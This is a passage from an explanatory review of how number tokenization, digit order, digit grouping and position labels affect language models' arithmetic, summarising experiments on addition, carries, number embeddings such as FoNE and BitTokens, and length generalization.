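If the output tokens change the task, comparing two language models on arithmetic may also mean comparing two tasks. To see how often researchers account for this, Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from four computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025.

Only 11 papers mentioned how the models tokenized numbers. Another 83, or 69% of the total, compared models with digit tokens against models with larger number tokens without noting the difference. Twenty tested only one kind of model, and six tested models whose tokenizers were not public.

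The survey shows that papers usually don't report the difference, but not that it changed any paper's conclusions. Baeumel and colleagues say that its effect may be very small in some comparisons. Their experiment also doesn't cover models that write out intermediate results before answering, which get many more forward passes. They recommend only that papers report number tokenization along with architecture, parameter count and training data.

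### Why sums of several tokens favour periodic embeddings

The output tokens can also affect how a model stores numbers. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from scratch on addition alone. In one task, the operands had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer split into groups of up to three. In the other, both operands and the sum were at most 999, so each was a single token.

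When a sum spans several tokens, each output token leaves out whatever carries into the next group. Take 347,285 + 231,940 = 579,225. The lower groups add up to 1,225, but the model has to write 225 and carry 1. In general, provided the groups line up by place value, each output token is

*c<sub>i</sub>* = (*a<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>* + *γ<sub>i</sub>*) mod 1000

where *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the matching groups of the operands and the carry *γ<sub>i</sub>* is 0 or 1. For the lowest group the carry is always 0.

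The lower groups 285 and 940 must therefore give the same output token as 100 and 125, although one pair adds up to 1,225 and the other to 225. On a number line these sums are far apart. On a circle with 1,000 positions they are the same point, and adding two angles carries out both the addition and the wrap from 999 back to 0. (Transformers trained on modular addition can learn to compute in this way.)

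Smaller circles also work if their period divides 1,000. Dropping the thousand from 1,225 gives 225, and both numbers leave remainder 5 when divided by 10 and remainder 1 when divided by 2. But the remainder when divided by 3 changes from 1 to 0. Periods such as 2, 5 and 10 are therefore useful for this task, while a period of 3 is not. In these models the same table supplies the input embeddings and the output scores, so any pressure to distinguish remainders in the output acts directly on the embeddings.

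Single-token addition has no such wrap because no sum exceeds 999. Its examples fit ordinary addition, addition mod 1000 and addition mod 1111 equally well. A model could still use residues, but the task doesn't require it to.

The experiments matched this analysis. On nine-digit addition, models trained with either the Muon or the AdamW optimizer reached near-perfect accuracy and developed the same periodic components. Linear probes recovered residues mod 2, 5 and 10 from the embeddings almost perfectly. On single-token addition, the periodic components varied with the optimizer and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance for every modulus. One AdamW run learned to add new pairs, but only after 1.5 to 2 billion training tokens. The other AdamW run never fitted all its training examples and stayed at chance on new ones. The successful run apparently learned addition without linearly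 separable residues in its embeddings.

The two tasks also differ in how often the model sees each sum. There are only about 500,000 single-token sums, so the model saw each one about a thousand times, whereas nine-digit sums almost never repeat. Fu and colleagues therefore also trained models on six-digit addition with two different tokenizers. The periodic components and separable residues appeared when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens. This comparison is better but still confounded, because a vocabulary with a token for every six-digit number is about a thousand times larger and each token occurs far less often.

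They also varied the base, again with six-digit addition:

| Base | Residues that the probes recovered |
|---|---|
| 10 | mod 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | mod 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | none |

The results for bases 10 and 15 show that the periods come from the notation and not from anything special about 2 and 5. But wrapping alone isn't enough to produce periodic embeddings. Output tokens in base 16 also wrap around, so from the derivation above we would expect periods of 2, 4, 8 and 16, yet the embeddings aren't periodic. Fu and colleagues point to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which addition mod 10 splits into independent additions mod 2 and mod 5, and addition mod 15 into additions mod 3 and mod 5. Addition mod 16 has no such split because 16 is a power of a single prime. But a sum's value mod 16 still determines whether it is even or odd, and the theorem doesn't explain why a model would fail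 to represent that.

In single-token addition, Baeumel and colleagues could recover the last digit of the sum (its residue mod 10) from the activations at "=", after the model had combined the operands. Fu and colleagues could not recover any residues from the embedding table, which contains what the model stores about each number before it computes anything. These results are compatible, because a network can start from embeddings without any visible order and still work out the last digit in its later layers. Both groups found that training on single-token sums often fails.

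Better embeddings can help with this. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), models trained from scratch added less accurately than pretrained ones until they were given a pretrained model's number embeddings, which have periodic components.

### Building the number into its token

A model can use a formula to compute a number's embedding from its digits or value, instead of learning a separate embedding for every number. The formula determines which operations are easy. It also lets one token represent a number such as 12345.6789. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues) reports that this number takes five tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer and ten with Llama 2's.

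The simplest formula, from *xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023), multiplies one learned vector by the number itself, so the vector for 6 is twice as long as the vector for 3. A separate output layer computes the predicted value from the final activation. The model's output then changes smoothly with the numbers in its input, and on two scientific datasets *xVal* interpolated better than text-based encodings.

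This method handles only a limited range of values. Transformers rescale their vectors to a standard length between layers, which erases much of the difference between 5,000 times a vector and 50,000 times the same one. Users therefore have to fit all values into the range from −5 to 5, which makes numbers that differ only in their later digits almost indistinguishable. A follow-up paper, *Interleaving Text and Number Embeddings to Solve Mathemathics Problems*, replaces the multiplication with a small neural network, partly to avoid clipping large values.

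FoNE uses angles instead of length. For each period *T* = 10, 100, 1000 and so on, it stores the pair cos(2π*x*/*T*), sin(2π*x*/*T*), and the model outputs each digit of the answer through its own pair. Adding a number rotates each pair. For 47 + 85, the angles for period 10 are 0.7 and 0.5 of a full turn. They add up to 1.2 turns, the same angle as 0.2, which gives the units digit 2. For period 100, the angles add up to 1.32 turns, and the remaining 0.32, which already includes the carry from the units, gives the tens digit 3.

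Multiplication has no comparable rule. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, show that a network would have to recover the digits from the angles, multiply them out with carries and convert the result back into angles. The higher digits of an integer product depend on more than one digit of each operand, but the units digit depends only on the two units digits. Their statement that every component of the answer depends on many components of both operands is therefore too strong.

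The choice of periods also matters. *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, by Hwang, Bae and Lee, uses one pair for each prime, so a model can do modular arithmetic by selecting the pair for the right prime.

Kreitner and colleagues propose BitTokens, which use the 64-bit format in which computers store decimal numbers, with one bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the significant digits. Each bit fills one position of the vector. The model predicts all 64 bits of the answer in one pass, and each bit has its own loss. This restores partial credit without adding output tokens, since the model makes 64 two-way choices instead of one choice among a huge number of values. The credit doesn't always follow numerical distance. If the answer is 7 (0111 in binary), the loss penalises 8 (1000) for four wrong bits and 3 (0011) for only one.

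They compared the encodings in models with 117 million parameters, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits:

| Encoding | Tokens per multiplication | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Mean of a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit tokens | 50 | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% | 97% |
| Groups of up to three digits | 32 | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% | 98% |
| xVal | 8 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 6% |
| FoNE | 8 | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% | 44% |
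| BitTokens | 8 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 53% |

The three middle columns show the share of answers that were exactly correct, for models trained on several tasks at once. The last column shows roughly the share of significant digits that were correct before the first error, for models trained only to compute means.

BitTokens performed clearly best on multiplication and division. On means, both encodings that spread the answer over several tokens did far better than all three single-token encodings. Computing the mean of a list takes several additions and a division. Kreitner and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of forward passes, since a model that writes digits can refine its answer over several passes, while a single-token model must compute the whole answer in one. Training with a separate loss for each bit doesn't remove that limit.

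The success of BitTokens also depended on details of the encoding and on the order of the training problems. The encoding includes the bits of each number's reciprocal, so the model can turn *a*/*b* into *a* × (1/*b*). Removing the reciprocal lowered the division score on the same digit-based measure from 0.995 to 0.351. Using decimal digits in place of bits lowered the multiplication score from 0.99 to 0.53. Training without ordering the problems from easy to hard lowered the multiplication score to 0.39, below the 0.48 of digit tokens under the same conditions.

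Other methods keep the ordinary tokens and add the number's value as information. The encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) combines periodic components, the number's sign and the logarithm of its size into a vector. One version replaces the number's text with this vector, and another adds it to the usual text tokens.

Dutulescu and colleagues put a special token in front of each number and leave its digits in place. A small network computes the token's embedding from the number's value. When the model is about to write a number, the value doesn't exist yet, so the model substitutes a prediction based on its current activation and then writes the digits one by one. Training it to do this takes two forward passes per example, which doubles the computation.

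In a small model trained from scratch on operands of up to seven digits, the better of two versions raised the share of exact answers from 68.7% to 72.4%. Most of the gain came from harder operations. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 64.6% on division and from 24.5% to 36.7% on multiplication, but by only about two points on addition. Almost all remainders were still wrong, with 7.6% correct without the special token and 5.1% with it. To find the remainder of 617 divided by 193, a model has to work out that 193 fits three times, multiply to get 579 and subtract to get 38, and it has to do most of this before it writes the first digit of 38.

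## Digit order and digit grouping in addition

Addition poses a milder version of this problem. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry into the hundreds only because the ones digits, which add up to 12, produce a carry into the tens. A model that writes the 4 first therefore needs all three columns at once, while one that writes the answer in reverse, as 2, 0, 4, can work on one column at a time.

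### How far a carry can travel

A column *i* with operand digits *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* and incoming carry *r<sub>i</sub>* produces a carry exactly when *a<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>* + *r<sub>i</sub>* ≥ 10. It never produces a carry if its digits add up to 8 or less, and always does if they add up to 10 or more. If they add up to exactly 9, the carry depends on the columns further right. Kim and No (2026) point out in *The Confidence Shortcut* that, with random digits, the chance of *w* columns in a row all adding up to 9 is 10<sup>−*w*</sup>. A model that checks one column to the right can therefore determine the incoming carry with certainty 90% of the time, and checking two columns raises this to 99%.

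*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) states the effect of digit order as two lemmas. An algorithm that writes the leading digit first needs every digit of both operands from the start. One that writes the units first needs only the two digits of the current column and the carry. The answer doesn't contain the carry, but a model can recover it, because a column has carried exactly when its answer digit is smaller than the sum of its two operand digits. In 147 + 255, the units column has the digits 7 and 5 and the answer digit 2, so it carried. Each step therefore needs five digits, two from the current column and three from the previous one, however long the numbers are.

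The first lemma describes the worst case, and language models seem to use much less information. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that models look one column ahead and guess the carry when the digits in that column add up to 9. They tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which give each digit its own token, on sets of three-digit sums with different carry patterns. The models usually got the hundreds digit right but struggled when the tens digits added up to 9, both with a carry from the units (246 + 155 = 401) and without one (256 + 142 = 398). Linear probes recovered the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time while the models were producing the hundreds digit.

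Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this heuristic would get 97.4% of leading digits right, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured. But they treat the 19 possible column sums as equally likely. A sum of 9 is the most common and comes from 10 of the 100 digit pairs, so the correct prediction is about 95%. Gemma scored 97% to 98%, which means it must have got more than half of the ambiguous cases right, so the heuristic predicts where these models fail better than it predicts how often they fail.

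It also explains why longer lists of numbers are harder to add. With four operands, a carry can be as large as 3, and 9 of the 37 possible column sums don't determine the carry into the next column on their own. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add up to 28, which alone would give a carry of 2, but the carry of 2 from the units raises the total to 30, so the carry is 3.

### Reversed answers and written-out steps

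In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested whether changing the format would help small models learn addition. They trained transformers with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits, using one token per character. They used four formats, all of which kept the operands in their usual order.

| Format | What the model writes for 128 + 367 | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
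| Plain | 495 | Levels off between 85% and 87% |
| Reversed | 594 | About 100%, after a sharp rise between 1,000 and 4,000 examples |
| Simplified scratchpad | Answer digit and carry for each column, then 495 | 100% with 2,000 examples |
| Detailed scratchpad | Full calculation for each column, then 495 | 100% with 1,000 examples |

Part of the gap between the first two rows may come from the dollar signs that began and ended the reversed examples but not the plain ones. The researchers introduced this symbol as a substitute for padding numbers to a fixed length, which had improved results for both formats in earlier trials. Plain order also doesn't prevent models from learning three-digit addition, since the best digit-token models in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* reached 100% in either order.

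Training with scratchpads takes fewer examples, but each example is much longer. When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate results in the simplified scratchpad with random ones, the model needed more training examples but still reached full accuracy. This makes it less clear how scratchpads help, and means a correct answer after a scratchpad doesn't show that the model used the steps it wrote.

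The choice of steps mattered too. For subtraction, the model used one scratchpad that first determined which operand was larger, and another that subtracted column by column and corrected the sign at the end. It did considerably worse with the first, mostly because it misidentified the larger operand.

The reversed models did not learn a single rule that they applied to every column, as a person would. Lee and colleagues removed every example with a 5 in the units position from the training data but left 5s in the other columns. On sums with a 5 in the units position, accuracy then fell to 66% for the reversed model and 77% for the plain one.

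### Which digits models learn first

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, found that models trained on reversed output learned the highest digit first and worked down to the units. If reversed output makes column addition the simplest procedure, one would expect the opposite order. They used almost the same architecture as Lee and colleagues but a million sums of four numbers, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 999. For 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, the plain models had to write 1740 and the reversed models 0471. During training, they tracked each digit's error rate separately.

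In both formats, the models learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units. The reversed models therefore learned their final output digit first. Models trained on the plain format also converged faster overall.

Zhao and colleagues explain the order by how single operand digits correlate with answer digits. If the other digits are random, an operand ending in 7 leaves every units digit of the sum equally likely, but an operand beginning with 9 makes a larger thousands digit more likely. This is the only correlation between one operand digit and one answer digit that a model can pick up at the start.

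In the lower columns, such correlations appear once the model has some information about carries. When adding two numbers, if one digit in a column is 7 and the column produces no carry, its answer digit must be 7, 8 or 9. The researchers measured these dependencies as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Each sharp drop in the training loss coincided with the model's predictions starting to reflect another of these dependencies.

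They then replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The models failed to learn the other three digits, whose error rates stayed around the chance level of 90%. Random labels could have disrupted training in general, so in another run they kept the labels correct but excluded the thousands digit from the loss. Error rates on the other digits again stayed near chance, this time for 800,000 steps. Randomizing the units digit instead did not impair learning of the higher digits.

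These results are hard to explain if the model learns column addition from the units up. In that procedure, the thousands digit depends on the lower columns but isn't used to compute anything else. Learning the thousands digit must give the network something that it then uses for the other digits. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this is information about carries, but they measured only the models' outputs.

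The same pattern also appeared in sums of two numbers, with reversed operands, with ten times as many parameters, and in a fine-tuned Pythia model with a billion parameters. With two other kinds of position label, the reversed models learned the upper three digits in the same order but had still not mastered the units after two million steps. In multiplication by a single digit, models instead learned from both ends of the product at once. That fits the explanation, because a single input digit gives some information about the units digit of a product. For example, multiplying by 8 always gives an even units digit.

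Lee and colleagues found that reversing the answer speeds up learning, but Zhao and colleagues found that it slows learning. Their training data may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues' 2023 training set had two operands and included every sum of two one-digit numbers, which show the column rule in isolation. With four operands, a single column has 10,000 possible digit combinations instead of 100, and uniform sampling almost never produces a sum of short numbers. No experiment has separated these factors.

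The order in which a model learns digits also doesn't determine which procedure it ends up with, so a model fully trained on the reversed format might still add by columns. But Zhao and colleagues show that training doesn't have to start with the procedure that looks simplest to a person, even when the format seems designed for that procedure.

### One model, two writing orders

Training in a different order can produce a different model, so the most direct test of writing order keeps the model fixed. Masked diffusion models allow this because they start from a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. Kim and No trained a tiny one, with two layers and 350,000 parameters, on 20,000 sums of 32-digit numbers. The leading digit was always on the left, and only the order in which the model filled the blanks varied.

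By default, such a model first fills whichever blank it is most confident about. In that order, it correctly answered 99.2% of sums in which at least 28 columns in a row each add up to 9. It answered all of them correctly when made to start from the units. The effect was larger in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, which failed on 8.5% of 200 such sums in its default order and on none when it started from the units.

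All the errors that Kim and No analysed in the small model were in the column just to the left of the run of nines. For example, when that column contained 5 and 1 and received a carry from far to the right, the correct digit was 7, but the model sometimes wrote 6. It behaved as if the carry coming in were the same as the carry going out, which the column's own digits determine. This shortcut became common in a version whose training followed the model's own confidence. In 751 test cases, that version filled this column before any part of the run, and it followed the shortcut every time. It was right in the 441 cases where the two carries agreed and wrong in the other 310.

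The order changed the task at each step. Because the weights were identical, the gap between the two orders can't come from a difference in what the models learned. But changing the order can't make up for a missing local rule. A model trained with a third method failed on about 97% of the longest runs in either order.

### When groups of three digits don't line up

Digits inside a three-digit token appear all at once, so order matters only between tokens. What matters now is where the cuts fall. Consider 8765432 + 4321098 = 13086530:

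| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First operand | 876, 543, 2 | 8, 765, 432 |
| Second operand | 432, 109, 8 | 4, 321, 098 |
| Sum | 130, 865, 30 | 13, 086, 530 |

Grouping digits from the right lines the groups up by place value, and each output token comes from one pair of operand tokens and a carry. For example, with three-digit groups and no incoming carry, 765 + 321 = 1086 gives the output token 086 and carries 1 to the next group on the left.

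With cuts from the left, the extra digit in the answer moves every boundary by one place, so no output token lines up with a pair of operand tokens. The first output token, 130, is 87 + 43, which uses only the first two digits of 876 and 432. The leftover 6 and 2 contribute to the next output token, 865, which is 654 + 210 plus a carry. The final 30 comes from 32 + 98, each split across two tokens. If the first operand were 4765432, the sum would be 9086530, which has as many digits as the operands, and the groups 908, 653 and 0 would line up with the operand tokens.

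Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, measured the effect of digit grouping in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokenizer groups digits from the left. They couldn't change the tokenizer, so they added commas to the numbers, writing 8,765,432 instead of 8765432. The commas become separate tokens and force the digits into groups from the right. On sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, with eight solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 got 75.6% right without commas and 97.8% with them.

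Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, so commas probably don't help just because people usually write long numbers with them. Separators that kept the digits grouped from the left added just as many tokens but often made accuracy worse, and adding spaces around the plus and equals signs didn't close the gap. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to come from extra tokens giving the model more computation before it answers.

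The errors depended almost entirely on the length of the answer. On sums written without commas, GPT-3.5 got 94% right when the answer was as long as the longer operand, but only 8.25% when it was longer than both. Nearly all the wrong answers in the second group had the first three digits correct and the fourth wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference.

In two thirds of the 900 sums in the first group, the operands had different lengths, so their digit groups didn't line up with each other. The model made only 56 errors across all 900 sums, so it got at least 90% of the misaligned ones right. Misaligned operands alone therefore caused little difficulty, but the model had trouble when the answer lined up with neither operand.

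Singh and Strouse take the regular errors as a sign of a systematic procedure. The errors rule out one simple candidate, adding the tokens in matching positions regardless of place value. That procedure would compute 543 + 109 for the second output token and usually get all three digits wrong. The model often missed only the first of them, the one digit in that token that comes from the first token of each operand. The same reasoning would predict equally frequent errors in the seventh digit, which begins the third token, but the model got that digit wrong only some of the time. The mechanism behind the error is still unknown.

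Most of the remaining errors, with and without commas, were off by one in the last digit of an output token, where a carry from the next token would be added.

GPT-3.5 could also convert between the two groupings. When the examples in the prompt repeated the problem with commas before solving it, the model did nearly as well as when the original problem had commas. Using commas only in the answer helped much less. Evidently the model could convert the grouping but didn't do so within a single forward pass.

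The gap was smaller in GPT-4, whose March 2023 version scored 84.4% without commas and 98.9% with them. It shrank further in the June version and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse attribute these differences to model size, assuming that GPT-4 is larger than GPT-3.5 and that Turbo is smaller than GPT-4. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), some newer models do at least as well with commas as without them, but Gemini 2.5 Pro does consistently worse on formatted numbers.

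Singh and Strouse call for a "gold experiment" that trains the same model with different number tokenizers. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* comes close. Its models had about 1.45 billion parameters and trained on about 120 billion tokens of text, code and mathematics. The scores are averages over arithmetic problems of several kinds:

| Digits per number | Groups of three from the left | Groups of three from the right | Single digits |
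|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| 2 | 43% | 46% | 44% |
| 3 | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 | 4% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 5% | 14% |

Grouping digits from the right worked slightly better than grouping them from the left, and single-digit tokens did far better than both on numbers with three or more digits. The two grouped models share a vocabulary, so the comparison between them is well controlled. The comparison with single digits is less well controlled because that model used a different tokenizer for all its text, and Hugging Face adjusted the number of layers to keep the models about the same size.

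### Frontier models on very long sums

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on adding pairs of random numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and at 20 digits most models already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually computed the sum with a short program.

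The researchers looked for two kinds of error. In a misalignment error, the answer starts with the same digits as the sum of one operand and a shifted copy of the other. For 555555 + 123456 = 679011, shifting the first operand one place to the left changes the sum to 5679006. In a close carry error, the first wrong digit is one too high when the column to its right totals 9, or one too low when that column totals 10.

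| Model | Tokens for numbers | Errors of these two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single digits (inferred) | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Groups of three (inferred) | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | Groups of three | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | Groups of three | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Single digits (inferred) | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Single digits | 55.6% |

Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the operands. The shift was most often one full token, which is three places for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o and one place for the Gemini and Gemma models. Singh and Strouse had expected single-digit tokens to avoid misalignment. These tokens do avoid mismatched groups, but in these tests the models that use them misaligned operands more often overall. One possible reason is that a 60-digit number is 60 tokens long instead of 20, which gives a model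 more chances to misalign the digits.

GPT-5 was more accurate when the operands' length was a multiple of three. Singh and Strouse's explanation for GPT-3.5 doesn't account for this pattern, because the sum of two random numbers of equal length has an extra digit about 60% of the time at any length. Bie and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to the last token, which has only one or two digits when a number's length isn't a multiple of three.

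Errors on close carries looked more independent of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a sum with *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. About a fifth of all columns involve a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. If *p* is 1%, the model would fail on 14% of such sums. This formula predicted fairly well where the first error fell, especially for Gemma 3, although several models were more reliable at the last close carry than it predicts.

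Close carries include the cases that a one-column lookahead can't resolve, but also some that it can. For example, a column whose digits add up to 8 never sends a carry on, even if it receives one and its total becomes 9. The prevalence of errors on close carries is therefore consistent with a short lookahead but doesn't establish it.

The newest models do much better. In October 2026, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon 20 sums at each of five lengths. All three got every sum of 10, 30 and 100 digits right:

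| Model | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Most of Gemini's failures came from running out of tokens. These models could use up to 32,768 tokens to reason and answer, so they could work through the columns before answering. Their scores don't measure how well they would do if they had to write the leading digit immediately.

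Mohsenvand also built a system in which an ordinary program, rather than the network, handles digit order and alignment. The program lays out the operands in columns and works leftward from the units. At each step, a model with 0.8 billion parameters receives an image of one column and its carry and returns the column's sum. Each of the two digits can be blank or 0 to 9, and the carry can be blank or 1, so there are 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 cases. Mohsenvand checked all of them and proved that a model that gets every case right will also get sums of any length right, provided the surrounding program works correctly. Without the extra training and the program, the model got none of the sums right, even at ten digits.

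## Position labels and the addition of numbers longer than those in training

In Mohsenvand's system, a program lines up the digits, so the network only has to add one column at a time. An ordinary transformer also has to find which digits belong together, and it uses position labels to do this. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, consider this the harder part of the problem. A column has few possible cases, and short sums already contain all of them, but the distance between matching digits changes with the length of the numbers.

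### Why a rule learned on short sums breaks

Padded with zeros, 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653 + 049 = 0702, and with every number written units first it becomes 356 + 940 = 2070. Each time the model writes an answer digit, the two operand digits it needs are 7 and 3 positions back from the latest token. For *n*-digit operands, these distances are 2*n* + 1 and *n*. On an eleven-digit sum, a model that attended 21 and 10 positions back, as ten-digit sums require, would take the first operand's digit from two columns too high and the second's from one column too high.

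A model trained on many lengths can't rely on a single distance and has to work out the distance from the length of the operands. Examples with up to ten digits don't determine what it will do with eleven. If the model learns a separate label for each absolute position, longer sums can also use labels that were never trained. The padded three-digit sum takes up 12 positions and a four-digit sum takes up 15, so a model trained only on sums of up to three digits still has random vectors for the last three labels.

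Zhou, Alon and colleagues found this kind of misalignment in models trained on numbers of up to ten digits and tested on eleven. The models often summed digits next to the correct ones. Writing each pair of matching operand digits side by side didn't help, because the errors moved to neighbouring positions in the answer.

### Giving matching digits the same label

Three remedies label digits by their place in the number instead of their place in the sequence. This is how they label 653 + 49 = 702, with ordinary positions in 653 + 049 = 2070 for comparison:

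| Digits | Ordinary positions | Index hints | Abacus embeddings | Position coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units: 3, 9, 2 | 3, 7, 9 | d, d, d | 1, 1, 1 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Tens: 5, 4, 0 | 2, 6, 10 | c, c, c | 2, 2, 2 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Hundreds: 6, 0, 7 | 1, 5, 11 | b, b, b | 3, none, 3 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Thousands: padding | 12 | a | none | 5 |

Index hints are extra tokens that mark each digit's place. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) writes 653 + 49 = 702, with the answer reversed, as a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9 = d2c0b7a0. The model can find the units digits by searching for the earlier d's and reading the digit after each one, wherever it is. The hints double the length of the sequence, and the model has to generate the ones in the answer.

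*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abacus embeddings, which need no extra tokens. The model adds a vector for each digit's position, counted from the start of the number, to that digit's embedding. Digits with the same place value get the same label only if every number is written with its units digit first. In the usual order, the 6 of 653 and the 4 of 49 would both get label 1.

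*Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) introduces position coupling, a closely related method developed at the same time. It keeps the operands in their usual order, pads them to equal length and reverses only the answer, whose position labels decrease from 8 to 5.

In training, all three methods use random offsets, starting the letters or numbers at a random point in each example or batch so that short problems also train the labels that only long problems will need. McLeish and colleagues drew the starting label from 1 to 100. The operands had up to 20 digits and the answers up to 21, so the highest label in training was 120, and their models worked on operands of up to about 120 digits.

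Random offsets alone are not enough for a model to add longer numbers. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues packed several examples into each training sequence and shifted them around, so that every ordinary position label got some training. Without hints, their models still did no better than chance on additions five or more tokens longer than those in training, so untrained labels can't be the only obstacle.

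### How far the labels reached

The main results from 2023 and 2024 are hard to compare directly, because the groups summarised their runs differently:

| Labels | Source | Digits in training | Digits in test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints | Zhou, Bradley and colleagues | Just over 40 | 50 | Perfect in most of 20 runs |
| Index hints and FIRE | Zhou, Alon and colleagues | Up to 40 | 100 | Over 98% in the best of 10 runs |
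| Abacus embeddings | McLeish and colleagues | Up to 20 | Up to 100 | 99.1%, mean of three runs |
| Position coupling | Cho and colleagues | Up to 30 | 200 | Over 95%, median of eight runs |

FIRE is a position label that adjusts attention scores using a learned function of the distance between two tokens, relative to the model's current position in the sequence. The figure for Abacus embeddings is an average over all operands longer than those in training, and it comes from a looped model, which applies the same layer repeatedly. The average was 92.9% with a standard architecture.

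Cho and colleagues also compared several methods on the same data, with up to 30 digits in training. Index hints worked up to about 50 digits and failed completely at 70 or more. Random offsets with ordinary labels did worse. Cho and colleagues wrote their own version of index hints because the original code wasn't available, so the comparison may understate how well hints work.

Longer training examples extended the range of every successful method. With position coupling, models trained on up to 10, 20 and 30 digits worked on numbers of up to 70, 135 and 200 digits, respectively. In the experiments with FIRE and index hints, models trained on up to 10 digits didn't generalize to longer numbers, those trained on up to 20 reached 25, and those trained on up to 30 reached 45.

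A decoder-only model can also be trained without position labels and still determine each token's position. For example, if an attention head spreads its weight evenly, the first token gets a weight of 1/*t* at position *t*. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained models with 107 million parameters on ten tasks, mostly with lengths up to 20, and tested them on lengths up to 40. The models without labels had the best average rank, ahead of those with four common kinds of label.

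A good rank doesn't mean much for addition, though. Zhou, Alon and colleagues put the length reached in that study at 1.125 times the training length, presumably nine digits instead of eight in the runs with written-out steps. In their own experiments, FIRE did clearly better than no labels. A single layer without labels can't distinguish reordered digits, and Cho and colleagues calculate that this limits its accuracy on three-digit sums to 6.2%.

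*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) leaves out position labels on the grounds that absolute ones make length generalization impossible. The results above show that this is not true in general, because models generalized to longer numbers with Abacus embeddings and position coupling, which are both forms of absolute label. But the sorting experiments suggest another reason to leave labels out, since models with labels learned more complicated procedures in preliminary runs, and these were harder to interpret.

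### Results from 2025 and 2026

Ordinary position labels still fail on longer sums. *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) tested a four-layer model with digit tokens and rotary labels, which depend on the distance between tokens. The model wrote its answers units first. It got 92.5% of twelve-digit sums and differences right, but none longer than those in training. When the researchers added information from the matching places of both operands at each step, using the same weights for every place, the model could also solve longer problems.

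Another approach keeps the ordinary labels and lengthens the training data gradually. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) starts with a model trained on reversed sums of up to 16 digits. The model generates answers to 50,000 sums that are one digit longer, trains on those answers, and repeats this with the next length. It reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits without matching labels or further correct answers from outside. By then it had trained on nearly every length up to 100, so each round tested generalization to sums only one digit longer.

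*Rational Transductors* (2026) instead changes the architecture. Its model carries a state from one step to the next and has no position labels. After training on 10 to 40 digits, it added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. The transformer in the comparison had a learnable label for each of 5,000 positions. Unless its training included random offsets, most of those labels were never trained, so its failure is weak evidence about whether attention can handle long carries.

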